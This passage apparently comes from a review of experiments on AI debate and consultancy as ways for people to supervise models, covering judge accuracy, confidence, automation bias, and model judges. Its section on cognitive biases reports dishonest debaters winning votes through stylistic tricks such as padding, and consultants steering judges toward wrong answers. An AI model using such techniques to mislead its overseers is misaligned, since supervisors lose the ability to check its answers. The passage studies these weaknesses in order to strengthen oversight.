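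Consultancy also made judges more confident without making them more accurate. In the study of scientific topics, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after a consultancy and from 58% to 68% after a debate. The COVID-19 study used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if she is right, 0 if she is wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their stated confidence after a consultancy scored worse than a constant 50% would have.

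Debate seems to help judges most when they are unsure at the start. In the COVID-19 study, its advantage over consultancy was 20 points among judges whose initial confidence was 40% or lower, but only 7 points among those whose confidence was 70% or higher. The scientific topics showed a similar tendency that was too weak to be significant.

The study of scientific topics also combined the judgments of people who had read the same debate. A majority vote among three judges was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Individual judges in the same experimental conditions were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself. When judges discussed the question with one another instead, they became more confident but no more accurate.

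### Knowing that the model is usually right

Real supervisors often see a model's answer and know that the model is usually right. This can make them prone to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct, and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what they already believe.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in two experiments with models from 2023. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first guess, chatted freely with a model and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Asked directly in advance, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Before the chat, half of the participants also read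 two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

Chatting with the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but copying its advance answers would have scored 75%. When the model's advance answer was wrong, people were right in 72 of 192 cases, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model's advance answer was right. At those rates, a judge would be more accurate copying any model that is right more than about 68% of the time. The rates for all judges in the COVID-19 consultancies are almost the same (84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong), even though those consultants had no record to inspire trust.

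Reading arguments for both answers made people follow the model less. Someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 83% without the arguments and about 74% with them. When the model was wrong, people who read both arguments were more accurate than those who read neither (p < 0.001), though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the difference was not significant in the planned test. Judges caught more of the model's errors without losing right answers, unlike in the open debates that Kenton and colleagues reconstructed.

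Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which someone overcame a wrong advance answer. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and argued for the right answer. In another 40, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. A judge can't rely on catching contradictions if the model is consistently mistaken or lies competently.

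The second experiment gave judges much more time and let them use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, each of whom answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written. For every wrong answer, experts had confirmed that at least one of these points was likely to help a nonexpert find the right answer.

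The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so after hours of research both groups were about as accurate as if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The best strategy may have been for participants to answer when they knew the answer and otherwise accept the model's, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

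### When presentation sways the verdict

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win votes by how it presents its case. They used four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had believed guilty. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. The judges had not read the story.

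The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as mistaking length for quality. They rewrote the honest and dishonest sides equally often. They kept a rewritten debate only if it won over at least one of six model judges and turned none against the rewritten side, so they selected the debates in which the rewriting was most likely to work.

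Each of 369 people judged one debate. They chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used an altered style and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift toward the side using the style (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). The four styles had estimated effects of 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. One of them also added a supporting reason, so its effect may not come from style alone.

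In debates with one altered side, about 59% of judges chose that side. When asked afterward, 30% of judges correctly identified which side had been altered. Those judges had chosen it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. The altered side was honest half the time, so a judge who discounts it loses as many right answers as she gains. It's also unclear whether noticing the altered style changed anyone's verdict, because a judge who had just rejected one side might have been more willing to call it biased.

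The researchers analyzed written explanations from 196 judges of altered debates, 121 of whom had sided with the altered debater. Only two of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies sided with that debater. Eight people are too few to support a conclusion, and all eight explanations came from the story that judges found easiest.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the honest side may have spoken first in the two easier stories. The main result doesn't have this problem, because both sides used the altered styles in every story.

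### Why the two October 2026 studies differ

One study measured how far judges' answers changed after a debate and found that debate moves people toward the truth. Liu and colleagues measured how much a change in one debater's style affected the verdict, and found that a debater can move people regardless of the truth. Both findings can be right, since the studies measured different effects. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition, so their result doesn't show that debate is worse than hearing one adviser, who could use the same styles unopposed.

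The honest debater also had an easier task in the study of scientific topics. It could point to well-documented facts, for example that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The rules required its opponent to stay consistent with the false general belief, so the opponent had to cast doubt on whether reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. In the detective stories, both debaters drew on the same facts, and the innocent suspect was a plausible culprit. Judges of those debates were right only about 52% of the time overall, and no more often when the debates were unaltered.

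When Liu and colleagues rewrote a debater's speeches, they also left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent was replying to the original versions and couldn't object to padding or a bad inference in the new ones. A live opponent might have reduced the effect. But a debater trained to win against real judges might find stronger techniques than the ones in Liu and colleagues' instructions.

If the 8.6-point shift carried over to the scientific topics and only dishonest debaters used the styles, judges' final accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%, removing about half of the gain from debate. If both sides learned the same styles, the effects might cancel, as the effects of general persuasive skill seemed to in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has tested this, because Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of the same debate.

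The studies also differ on whether a supervisor can rely on a judge's confidence. On the scientific topics, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same analysis. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Rechecking only the verdicts that judges were unsure of would have worked fairly well in the first study but failed in the second.

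### Training judges

None of these experiments compared trained judges with untrained ones, but they give some reason to doubt that general advice would help. Recchia and colleagues taught all the participants in their first experiment to cross-examine the model and ask for its detailed reasoning, and people still did worse than the model alone. Offering a possible bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with the bias in their debate followed the altered side as often as anyone else, and experience judging debates didn't improve accuracy.

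Teaching judges to look for a particular kind of evidence may work better, but the right kind depends on the question. In one detective story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with 4 of 16 for the others. Many of the others had focused on a suspect's large coat pockets and ignored the thief's heel marks in the carpet. In another story, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding. Such checklists have made courtroom decisions more consistent, but nobody has tested them on these debates.

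The evidence is better for letting a judge hear an opposing case than for warning her about bias. An opposing case helped judges keep correct answers in both studies that recorded initial beliefs, and it helped people catch the model's errors in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Supervisors could also record each judge's answer before the experts speak. On questions with known answers, this would show whether a judge tends to abandon right answers or keep wrong ones, and the two habits call for different training.

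### Replacing people with models

Model judges are cheaper than people and can be more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave some model judges personas that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for model judges without personas. The paper presents this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models.

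The model judges may have already known many of the answers, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also records their answers before the debate. The researchers tested the models as they were, and then with instructions that assigned them a true general belief in half of the cases and a false one in the other half.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned beliefs, before → after debate |
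|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% (p = 0.022) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% (p = 0.044) | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

Changes without a p-value are not statistically significant. When models were not assigned beliefs, every model in the table finished well above the 57.6% accuracy that people reached, but only GPT-5.2 clearly benefited from the debate. The debate lowered the accuracy of a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing.

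When Claude was assigned a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. When it was assigned a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after a debate but fell from 92% to 75% after a consultancy. Claude seems to have gone along with a single adviser whatever its assigned belief, but to have kept that belief when it heard two advisers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, improving from 4% to 20% when it was assigned a false belief. People who began with a false belief improved more, from 20% to 44%.

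This comparison may be unfair to the models. The people in the study actually held their beliefs, while the models were told to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept repeating the false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

Adding more copies of a model didn't improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, and panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three. In seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the reason for the gain.

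Model judges may also share people's weaknesses. Every rewritten detective debate had persuaded at least one model before any person read it, and some of the model judges in the proposer-critic debates summarized a critic's objection without checking it. A model's high score on familiar facts is therefore little evidence that it can replace people on questions it couldn't answer alone, which are the questions a supervisor needs experts for.
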